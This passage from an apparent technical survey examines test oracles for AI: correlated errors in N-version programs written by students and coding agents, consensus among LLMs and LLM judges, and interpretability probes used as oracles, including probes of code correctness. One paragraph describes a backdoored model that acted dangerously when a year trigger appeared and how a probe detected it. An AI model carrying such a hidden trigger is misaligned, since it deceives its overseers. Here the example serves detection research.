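Differential testing relies on the assumption that versions fail on different inputs. The strongest form of this assumption is statistical independence, which means that whether one version fails on an input doesn't affect how likely another is to fail on it. If two versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both fail on one input in a million.

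Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program for the same anti-missile problem. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong.

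The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a single program from the other university also failed on all of them. That second program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two had failed independently, they probably wouldn't have shared even one failure.

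The researchers described two of the shared faults in detail and blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. In one, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers to the same mistakes, but left this for further study. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the experiment tested a single hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures. They had also written in their original paper that the result showed N-version programming to be less reliable than the theory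 predicted, not useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked each for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million inputs.

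| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 126 | 115 |

The agents' failures were again far from independent. Most of the shared failures came from a single mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Using a different programming language did not prevent the mistake. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly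 the same inputs.

### Why voting helped anyway

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible sets of three versions and counted a set as failing whenever at least two of its members failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for sets of three. The worst set failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version.

This is compatible with the shared failures, because a vote among three versions removes any failure that only one of them has. The published totals are almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and nearly all other failures were unique to one version. A random set of three contains at least two of those 18 versions 31% of the time, so the vote would fail on about 131 of the 419 inputs on average.

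On this account, the shared failures contribute about 157 to the mean of 387 for single versions, and the other 230 come mostly from the one very bad version. Voting eliminated almost all of the 230 but reduced the 157 only to 131. If more than half of the versions had made the same mistake, voting would have made those failures more common.

The experiment used a single specification, so it cannot show how much voting helps in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, most of them smaller or older than those in the other study, on 224 programming-contest problems. They first discarded programs that failed basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs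 had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the programming language or prompt style made little difference.

Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, so comparing versions helps less on the inputs where testers most need it.

### The formula for shared error

How much a second version is worth depends on both versions' error rates and on the correlation between their errors. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the error rates. For each input, score a version 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ be the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of scores. Both versions are then wrong on a share of inputs equal to

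*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))·√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the covariance of the two lists, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

Suppose a model under test is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and a second model that serves as the check is wrong on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of questions. If ρ is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2%, for a total of about 2.5%. The overlap can be at most 5%, because the models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. (With these error rates ρ reaches its maximum at about 0.69. It can equal 1 only if both versions have the same error rate.)

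On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The formula therefore determines how well the comparison works as an oracle:

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.3 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Share of the tested model's errors missed | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Questions on which the models disagree | 14% | 10% | 5% |
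| Error rate when they agree | 0.6% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

Shared errors also reduce the number of disagreements. A tester who sees few disagreements may conclude that both models are accurate when they are making the same mistakes.

Correlation matters more as errors become rarer. When two versions have the same small error rate, the share of one version's errors that the other repeats is approximately the correlation, ρ. If two models each err once in 1,000 answers and ρ is 0.3, they are both wrong about 300 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. More accurate versions make fewer errors in total, but comparing them still misses about 30% of those errors unless the correlation also falls.

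### How often language models give the same wrong answer

If a question has several possible wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which shows the tester a problem. The rate of missed errors is therefore the share of questions both models get wrong, multiplied by the fraction of those on which their wrong answers match.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option, using hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the second, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

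Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement beyond random choice is expected, since a well-written question has some wrong options that are more tempting than others. Still, comparing models misses a shared error whether it comes from a tempting option or a flaw in shared training data.

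Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because wrong answers counted as correct when both models had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

### When a consensus of models can be trusted

Studies from 2026 reach quite different conclusions about panels of models. The most favourable is *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models from different companies each solved a problem once, without seeing the others' work, and Liu counted how often a unanimous answer was right.

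| Benchmark | Form of the answer | Unanimous answers that were right | All four gave the same wrong answer (share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Free response | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Four options | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | Up to ten options | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The panel was unanimous on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, so its high accuracy did not come from answering only a few easy ones. Liu reports a mean error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, well above the 0.3 in the worked example. Consensus still worked because a hard mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail on the same problem rarely give the same wrong answer.

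Liu calls the rate at which all the models agree on one wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no threshold for agreement can remove those cases. In the simplest version of Liu's model, each question has one especially attractive wrong answer, and a model that errs gives it with probability *s*. For *M* models, the floor is *s*ᴹ multiplied by the probability that all *M* are wrong. When four models are all wrong, they all give the attractive answer in 0.16% of cases if *s* is 0.2 and in 41% if *s* is 0.8.

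The results for science and general knowledge are less certain. The GPQA figure is based on about 26 unanimous answers, six of them wrong. Liu's panel got only 37% of GPQA questions right, although one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 63% on a sample of the same benchmark in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), so something in Liu's set-up may have held the models back. But Liu inspected the unanimous errors on GPQA and found recognisable shared habits, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

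Ding's own results give more reason for scepticism. The main experiment measured agreement between repeated answers from a single model, which is weaker evidence than agreement between different models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question were the same, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller comparison of models from different companies, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Each model's tendency to favour certain options would account for about five matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 was inconclusive. The samples are small, and Ding notes that some questions may have incorrect answer keys.

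Consensus did worst among models that judge other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. As with yes-or-no questions, judges that are both wrong must agree. The main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.21. To express what this costs, the researchers used a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information:

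*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ̄)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the mean correlation. Ten judges with a mean correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91 to 93% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

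Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the researchers' estimate for the small models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, while the stronger judges were wrong on only about 8%, so a few bad labels could account for much of the stronger judges' apparent overlap in errors. The same problem affects any finding that more accurate models share more errors, including that of Kim and colleagues.

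A tester might respond by adding judges with different weaknesses, which helps only if the new judges don't make too many errors. The small models' errors had a mean correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong models. Hossain and colleagues combined five small judges with six strong ones, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly better than the six strong judges alone (90.0%) but not as good as the panel of three. On a second dataset, where the strong judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

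Consensus is therefore most informative when correct versions must agree and wrong ones can differ in many ways. Computer programs often meet both conditions, because a tester can compare what they do on many inputs. Liu ran the models' programs for HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, on the same inputs. When all the programs behaved identically, 95.2% passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9% when their behaviour differed. But a single misconception can still lead many programs to the same wrong results, as in the coding agents' mistake with circles.

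Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models will fail differently. A tester can measure how much their failures overlap on a sample of cases with known answers and choose versions accordingly, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for judges. The same formula applies to any pair of checks, including two that read a model's activations.

When answers are open-ended, differential testing has the same problem as metamorphic testing, because the software that compares the outputs makes errors of its own. Even when two models agree on a correct answer, their agreement is not evidence that either reached it honestly or for acceptable reasons.

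## How an interpretability tool can give a verdict

Metamorphic and differential testing compare outputs, so they cannot detect an error that all the compared outputs share, and they rarely show whether a model reached a correct answer for acceptable reasons. A tool that reads activations uses different evidence. But a test oracle has to accept or reject, and most interpretability tools instead produce something like a score or a few descriptive phrases.

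Early interpretability research was largely manual, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Around 2015, researchers inspected the neurons of small language models one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. (A neuron is a unit of the network that computes one of its activations.) Inspecting neurons one at a time is far too slow for a model with millions of them, so researchers have automated parts of the work. Software now fits classifiers to activations, writes descriptions of neurons and answers questions about what a model represents. Investigator agents also choose which experiments to run.

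| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | A number between 0 and 1 for one fixed property | People, an answer key, or examples written to have the property |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Known instructions, existing datasets and the text itself |
| Automatic description | Activations, sometimes with the texts that produced them | A short text | Mostly none: software scores the text by how well it predicts or reconstructs activations |

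### Probes

A probe predicts one property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results, together with a constant *b*:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The logistic function then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a probe predicts whether a film review is favourable from a layer with only three activations per token. The probe's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and *b* is −1. For a review with activations 0.8, −1.5 and 0.4, the total is 1.6 + 1.5 + 0.2 − 1 = 2.3, and *p* is about 0.91. For a review with activations 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the total is −1.3 and *p* is about 0.21. The probe rates the first review as probably favourable and the second as probably not.

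To find the weights, a tester runs the model on reviews with known labels and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. A training program then adjusts the weights until *p* is close to 1 for the favourable reviews and close to 0 for the others. The language model does not change. With 4,096 activations per token, the probe has 4,097 numbers to fit, enough to fit accidental patterns in a small dataset. Researchers therefore often train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If the second probe does almost as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode the property.

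The labels don't have to include examples of the fault itself. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a planted behaviour. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. The researchers wrote pairs of short exchanges in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activations for "no" from the average for "yes" and used the differences as weights to score the model's activations on other prompts. A prompt that triggered the planted behaviour scored higher than one that did not more than 99% of the time (this figure is called the AUROC, or AUC, and guessing would give 50%). But the researchers thought the task was easy, because the activations in the two conditions were so far apart that many choices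 of weights would have separated them.

High accuracy shows that someone can decode a property from the activations, not that the model uses it. Some information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on the output. To test this, researchers can remove the part of the activations that the probe reads:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Here *h* and *w* are the lists of activations and weights, *w*·*h* is their weighted sum and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. In the film example, the removal changes the first review's activations to about −0.46, −0.87 and 0.09, whose weighted sum is zero. The probe now gives the same answer for every review. If the model's behaviour changes, it was probably using the information, although the removal may have damaged something else. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may still be using another copy of the information.

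### Activation oracles

A tester needs a new probe for every property. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained activation oracles for four language models, including Llama 3.3 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each activation oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read.

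To ask about a film review, the tester runs the model under test on the review and records the activations of, say, three tokens at layer 18. The prompt to the activation oracle then consists of the layer number, three question marks as placeholders and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" Software adds one recorded list of activations, *v*, to the activation oracle's own list, *h*, at each placeholder:

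*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same magnitude as the one already there, so activations from different layers have comparable strength. The activation oracle then writes its answer.

It learned to do this from about a million training examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about instructions.** The model under test had instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. The instructions supplied the right answer.
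- **Yes-or-no questions about a text.** These came from seven existing datasets, which already had labels for properties such as sentiment or whether a statement is true.
- **Missing text.** Given the activations of up to 20 tokens, the activation oracle had to predict the tokens that came just before or after them. The text itself supplied the answer, so the researchers could make as many of these examples as they wanted.

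The researchers wanted a tool that could also answer questions unlike those in its training. In one test, they used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Given one such model's activations, the activation oracle correctly answered "tree", a word that appeared nowhere in the prompt. However, activation oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts.

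### Automatic descriptions

With a probe or an activation oracle, the tester decides what to ask. Automatic descriptions can also include properties that nobody thought to ask about. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe individual neurons of the older GPT-2. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) outlines the usual procedure. A person or a language model looks at the texts on which a neuron is most active and writes down what they have in common. The description is then scored on how well it predicts the neuron's activity on other text.

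Researchers later applied the same procedure to features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and each pattern in the dictionary is a feature. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, but training doesn't name them, so someone has to do so afterwards. A name can score well for the wrong reason. For example, a feature called "praise" might respond to exclamation marks, which often accompany praise in film reviews. The name would predict the feature's activity well on those reviews but poorly on angry letters with exclamation marks.

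Natural language autoencoders describe a whole list of activations at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations in place of a word and writes a few short phrases. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those phrases and tries to reproduce the original activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for this design: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers cannot check the description directly. They score it by the reconstruction instead:

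1 − (mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the original list, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average list over all the test cases. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and giving the average list every time scores 0. According to Šekrst and Geld, the versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that this score measures whether a text identifies the activations, not whether it describes them correctly. An airport code identifies a city without describing it, and two copies of a model trained together could in principle develop a code of their own. Recognising this risk, the method's developers first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of the text and then penalised it for drifting from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable but does not make them true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) partly support the objection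 in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They tested whether the descriptions revealed facts of interest to an auditor, such as whether the model had been misled by a hint or had made something up. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but extended training could make some of them worse.

### From description to verdict

An interpretability tool becomes a test oracle only when the tester adds a rule for which internal states are acceptable in which circumstances. Without that rule, even an accurate description of a model's internal state doesn't give a verdict. Suppose a probe gives a 97% probability that a model represents the sentence it is writing as false. A tester should reject the sentence if the model is giving tax advice, but there is nothing wrong with it if the model is writing lines for a dishonest character in a play.

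Write *a* for the observed behaviour, including the activations, *T* for the tool and *R* for the rule. The oracle is then

*D*(*a*) = *R*(*T*(*a*), *a*)

The tool turns the activations into a reading, and the rule uses the reading and the task to give "accept", "reject" or no verdict. Mughal and Bilal make a related distinction for ordinary software, between the source of an oracle's authority and the mechanism that computes pass or fail. Reading activations is part of the mechanism, so the authority to call a state unacceptable has to come from elsewhere, such as a policy or a person's judgement.

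With a probe, the rule usually includes a threshold. For instance, the tester might reject tax advice when *p* is above 0.9. A lower threshold misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms. The tester can also use two thresholds and withhold a verdict when *p* falls between them.

Some tools seem to give verdicts without a separate rule. If people label examples as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and train a probe on them, the rule is in the labels, and the probe extends it to new cases. A tester can also ask an activation oracle whether an assistant is breaking the refund policy. The oracle will answer yes or no, but unless the prompt includes the policy, the answer depends on what it learned about refund policies in training.

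A verdict can be wrong because the tool describes the activations incorrectly or because the rule forbids something harmless. These faults need different fixes, and a tester who only counts wrong verdicts cannot tell which fix is needed.

One option is for a person to give the verdict after reading the tool's explanation. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez imagines a doctor who asks a diagnostic system why it suspects iron deficiency. The explanation is that the system linked the patient's tiredness to a deficiency common in that age group. The doctor knows that the deficiency looks different in a group the patient belongs to, so the doctor rejects the diagnosis. Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice such errors. This gives a human oracle better evidence, but a person still has to read every explanation.

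Automating the verdict is more controversial. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for finding cases that deserve a closer look, but list "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" among the inappropriate uses of probes. Their main concern is that a probe does not show what causes the model's behaviour. A test oracle only has to be right at a known rate, so a correlation can be enough. However, a correlation that has nothing to do with how the model works is more likely to fail on new kinds of input.

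### The right label for the wrong reason

Suppose a text classifier correctly labels the review "A warm, funny film. We saw it on Friday" as favourable, but does so because of the word "Friday", which happened to appear mostly in favourable reviews during training. An oracle that checks the label against an answer key accepts the result. An explanation method that ranks words by how much they contributed to the label puts "Friday" at the top. This ranking only describes how the classifier reached the label. To reject the result, the tester also needs a rule that the most influential words should be relevant to the label.

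People used to apply this rule by hand, reading each explanation and deciding whether it was plausible. In 2024, researchers automated this step for text classifiers and called the result a "trustworthiness oracle". It checked whether the words that contributed most to a prediction were related in meaning to the predicted class. For this it used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. The check is a rough substitute for judging whether a reason is plausible, because a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a review without being closely related to praise or criticism.

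*UntrustVul* (Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to classifiers that look for security flaws in program code. In one example, a detector correctly flagged a function with almost 100% confidence. The flaw was in a line that opened a file without checking whether its name led to a different file. That line contributed only 8% to the prediction, while two lines in an unrelated branch of the code contributed 27% and 18%. A programmer who relied on these percentages might try to fix the wrong lines. A second detector also flagged the function, but in its case the faulty line contributed most, at 32%.

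*UntrustVul* counts a highlighted line as irrelevant if it resembles no known vulnerable line and doesn't influence any highlighted line that does. The paper tested this rule on 115,000 predictions from four detectors. The rule's AUC was between 70% and 88%, so it usually ranked predictions with bad reasons as less trustworthy than those with good ones. The detectors' own confidence was almost useless for this purpose, since its correlation with how well the highlighted lines matched the real flaws ranged from −0.19 to 0.11.

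These results test the rule better than they test the highlights it is applied to. Nguyen Tung and colleagues counted a prediction as trustworthy if the highlighted lines overlapped with the vulnerable ones, but they did not test whether the highlights showed what the detector had relied on. In the examples above, the highlights came from attention weights, numbers inside the network that control how much each token draws on the others. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that attention weights are only weakly related to what affects the output. An alarm could therefore mean either that the detector relied on the wrong lines, or that it relied on the right lines and the highlights failed to show this.

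*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests what a classifier relies on by editing its input. It uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Pairs containing the word "never" have 2.86 times the odds of being contradictions, but a classifier trained on the data may not use the word as a shortcut. A language model proposes such patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Another model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and software checks whether the classifier becomes less likely to give the associated label. Of ten patterns, the older classifiers BERT and RoBERTa relied on nine and six respectively. A similar test on sentiment found no shortcuts that the classifiers used.

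*UNMASK* detects bad reasons without reading any activations. Several popular explanation methods also work without activations, by deleting or replacing words and observing how the output changes. An interpretability tool is therefore needed only for reasons that such methods cannot expose. The best candidates are reasons that cannot be removed by editing the input, such as a goal that the model acquired in training.

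### Why ordinary assertions are easier to write

An assertion such as `balance >= 0` also combines a reading with a rule. The programmer chose what the number stands for, so the reading cannot be wrong about its meaning. The rule follows from the same choice, assuming the bank doesn't allow overdrafts.

Activations have no such intended meanings, and early attempts to write specifications for neural networks mostly avoided referring to activations. *SOCRATES* (2020), which describes a platform for analysing networks, lists many assertion languages for ordinary programs. They range from simple checks on a program's state to Hoare logic, which states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs. But the platform's own language for networks can refer only to inputs and outputs.

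*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes using a pattern of neuron activity as the specification for a class of images, such as the digit 7, without interpreting the individual neurons. The researchers tried this on small image classifiers. The patterns come from the network's own activity on sample data, so a match shows that the network is working as it did on those samples. If the network learned a shortcut from them, the pattern may include the shortcut.

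The rules in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) look more like ordinary assertions. One requires the concept "wheels" to be more strongly present than "ears" whenever a classifier predicts "truck". This rule is easy to understand and justify. The difficulty is now in reading the concepts from the network, which has no variable called `wheels`. Someone has to find the activations that represent wheels and show that they do so reliably. They may have to repeat this work for the next version of the network, whereas a new version of a banking program will probably still have a variable called `balance`.

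For language models, writing a rule about which internal states are acceptable can be as hard as reading those states. A rule that a classifier shouldn't identify trucks by their ears is easy to write, but nobody can list the acceptable internal states for a model summarising a contract. Interpretability tools are therefore more likely to work as oracles for narrow properties than for the overall quality of an answer.

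### The argument in five premises

The case for interpretability as a partial oracle can be reconstructed as five premises. Evidence for one premise may have little bearing on the others.

1. **A model's internals carry information about whether its behaviour is acceptable.** A model computes its behaviour from its activations, so if it processes acceptable and unacceptable cases differently, the difference must be there. But a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may process this error exactly as it processes facts.

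2. **A tool can read this information on cases unlike those it was fitted on.** If a model represents a property in the same way across many subjects, a tool fitted on a few of them should work on the rest. However, the tool may have learned something that merely accompanied the property in its training examples, as with praise and exclamation marks.

3. **The tool's errors are not merely those of output-based checks.** Two models can write the same text from different activations, and only a tool that reads the activations can tell them apart. But people or models usually produce the training labels by reading text, so the tool may learn to repeat their mistakes.

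4. **The tool finds faults that cheaper checks miss.** An output-based check has little to work with when a model gives a correct answer for an unacceptable reason. Yet if that reason ever leads to bad behaviour, a paraphrase, an edited input or a second model may expose it at lower cost.

5. **Testers can establish the tool's error rate although the full oracle is missing.** They can measure it on cases with known verdicts, such as planted behaviours or the exactly solvable problems that *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses to test language models that write explanations. But these cases may differ from real ones in the very respects that make real ones hard to judge, and then the measured rate will not carry over.

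An interpretability tool can still be useful if some of the premises fail. If premise 5 fails, the tool can suggest where to look, but a person has to confirm each alarm and nobody knows how many faults it has missed. If premise 3 fails, the tool's agreement with an output-based check adds little confidence, for the same reason that agreement between two similar models adds little. If only premise 4 fails, the tool is a partial oracle, but testers can get the same verdicts with less effort.

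## Reading the correctness of code from a model's activations

Code is well suited to testing the first two premises, that activations carry information about whether a model's behaviour is acceptable and that a tool can read this information on new cases. Most of what language models write has no reference answer to check it against, but developers can run a program against a test suite. Researchers can use the results to label programs as right or wrong, fit a probe on some of them, and count its mistakes on the others.

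### Oracles learned from labelled runs

Software engineers had already trained classifiers to stand in for missing oracles. *Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle* (Ibrahimzada and Tekinoglu, 2022) presents SEER, a neural network that reads a Java method and a test with its expected result deleted, and predicts whether the method passes. SEER was trained on about 100,000 pairs of tests and methods, most with seeded faults, from 17 open-source projects. It classified about 93% of the held-out pairs correctly. It was right 95% of the time for methods with seeded faults, but only 80% of the time for methods with real bugs.

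On projects outside its training data, 77% of the tests that SEER expected to pass did pass. The paper calls the drop in performance negligible, but about 78% of all tests in those projects pass, so a "pass" from SEER carried no information. (This assumes that the paper calculated the figure as it did in its main experiment.)

*BASHIRI* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2025) records which lines of a program run and what values the variables take, then fits a decision tree to runs that someone has labelled as passing or failing. On new inputs to eight Python programs, it was right 95% of the time. Once developers had fixed the bugs, so that every run should have passed, it was right only 60% of the time. The published totals imply that each of the 240 learned oracles either accepted all ten of its runs on the fixed program or rejected all ten.

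Probes for code, like both tools, need labelled examples, so they can extend an existing oracle to new cases but cannot replace it.

### OPENIA and AUTOPROBE

For *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025), Bui, Vu and colleagues had five open models write ten solutions to each of about 2,500 programming tasks. The models were versions of DeepSeek Coder, Code Llama and Magicoder with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, all far weaker than current models. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short standalone functions, and from DevEval, which asks for functions that fit into existing software projects. The researchers used the benchmarks' own tests to label each solution correct or incorrect.

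The tool OPENIA reads the last layer's activations at the last token of the response. The model has processed all of the code by then, so these activations can reflect any part of it. A small neural network with two hidden layers uses them to predict whether the code is correct.

The first test used one benchmark, with 90% of the tasks for training and the rest for testing. OPENIA classified 73 to 79% of the programs correctly, depending on which model wrote them. Classifiers that read only the finished code got 64 to 75% right, and the models themselves got 38 to 68% right when asked whether their own code was correct. But o4-mini, a more capable model from 2025, got 75 to 86% right when asked the same question.

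The token OPENIA reads can greatly affect whether it accepts a piece of code. For one MBPP task, three models wrote almost the same wrong function, which checked whether a number was the sum of two squares instead of the difference. OPENIA rejected one model's version and accepted the other two. The responses ended with different words, so OPENIA was reading activations for different tokens.

This example comes from Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, which presents a successor called AUTOPROBE. It reads four tokens, the first and last of the response and the first and last of the code, at regularly spaced layers. Each list of activations *h*ᵢ gets a weight

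*α*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*ₙ)), where *s*ᵢ = *w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*

The weights add up to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* together with the classifier, so the tool learns which tokens and layers to rely on. For code that Code Gemma wrote for MBPP, the learned weights raised accuracy on held-out tasks from 70% to 76%.

Premise 2 depends on results from outside the training benchmark. The table shows the accuracy on HumanEval of probes trained on MBPP, alongside the score from always choosing the more common verdict.

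| Model that wrote the code | Same verdict every time | OPENIA | AUTOPROBE | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53% | 66% | 63% | 93% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79% | 65% | 71% | 94% |
| Code Llama 7B | 61% | 69% | 68% | 97% |
| Code Llama 13B | 59% | 64% | 68% | 95% |
| Magicoder 7B | 73% | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| Code Gemma 7B | 56% | 61% | 65% | 91% |

For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, accepting every program would have been more accurate than using either probe. For the other four models, the probes were 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than giving every program the same verdict. Bui and colleagues attribute part of OPENIA's drop to differences in prompt wording between the two benchmarks. In a preliminary experiment, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. The judge's scores may be inflated, because HumanEval has been public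 since 2021 and o4-mini may have seen its solutions in training.

The judge is no longer ahead of the probes on DevEval, where its input is one function without the rest of the project. It classified 70 to 87% of those programs correctly, compared with 75 to 86% for OPENIA and 76 to 87% for AUTOPROBE. However, 75 to 88% of the DevEval programs were incorrect, so labeling every program incorrect would have scored about as well as either probe.

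Probes also transfer poorly between models. Vu and colleagues trained AUTOPROBE on two models' activations and tested it on a third. When the third model was Code Llama, AUTOPROBE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.77 to 0.52. All three models have 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token, but the activation at a given position can represent different things in different models.

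### Difficult tasks and wrong answers

A probe can score well by detecting how hard the task is, without using any information about the program itself. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and 90% of the programs for easy tasks are correct, compared with 10% for hard tasks. A probe that accepts every program for an easy task and rejects every program for a hard one will be right 90% of the time. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct program above a random wrong one, is also 90% if ties count as half. But it gives every program for the same task the same score, so it can't be used to choose between them.

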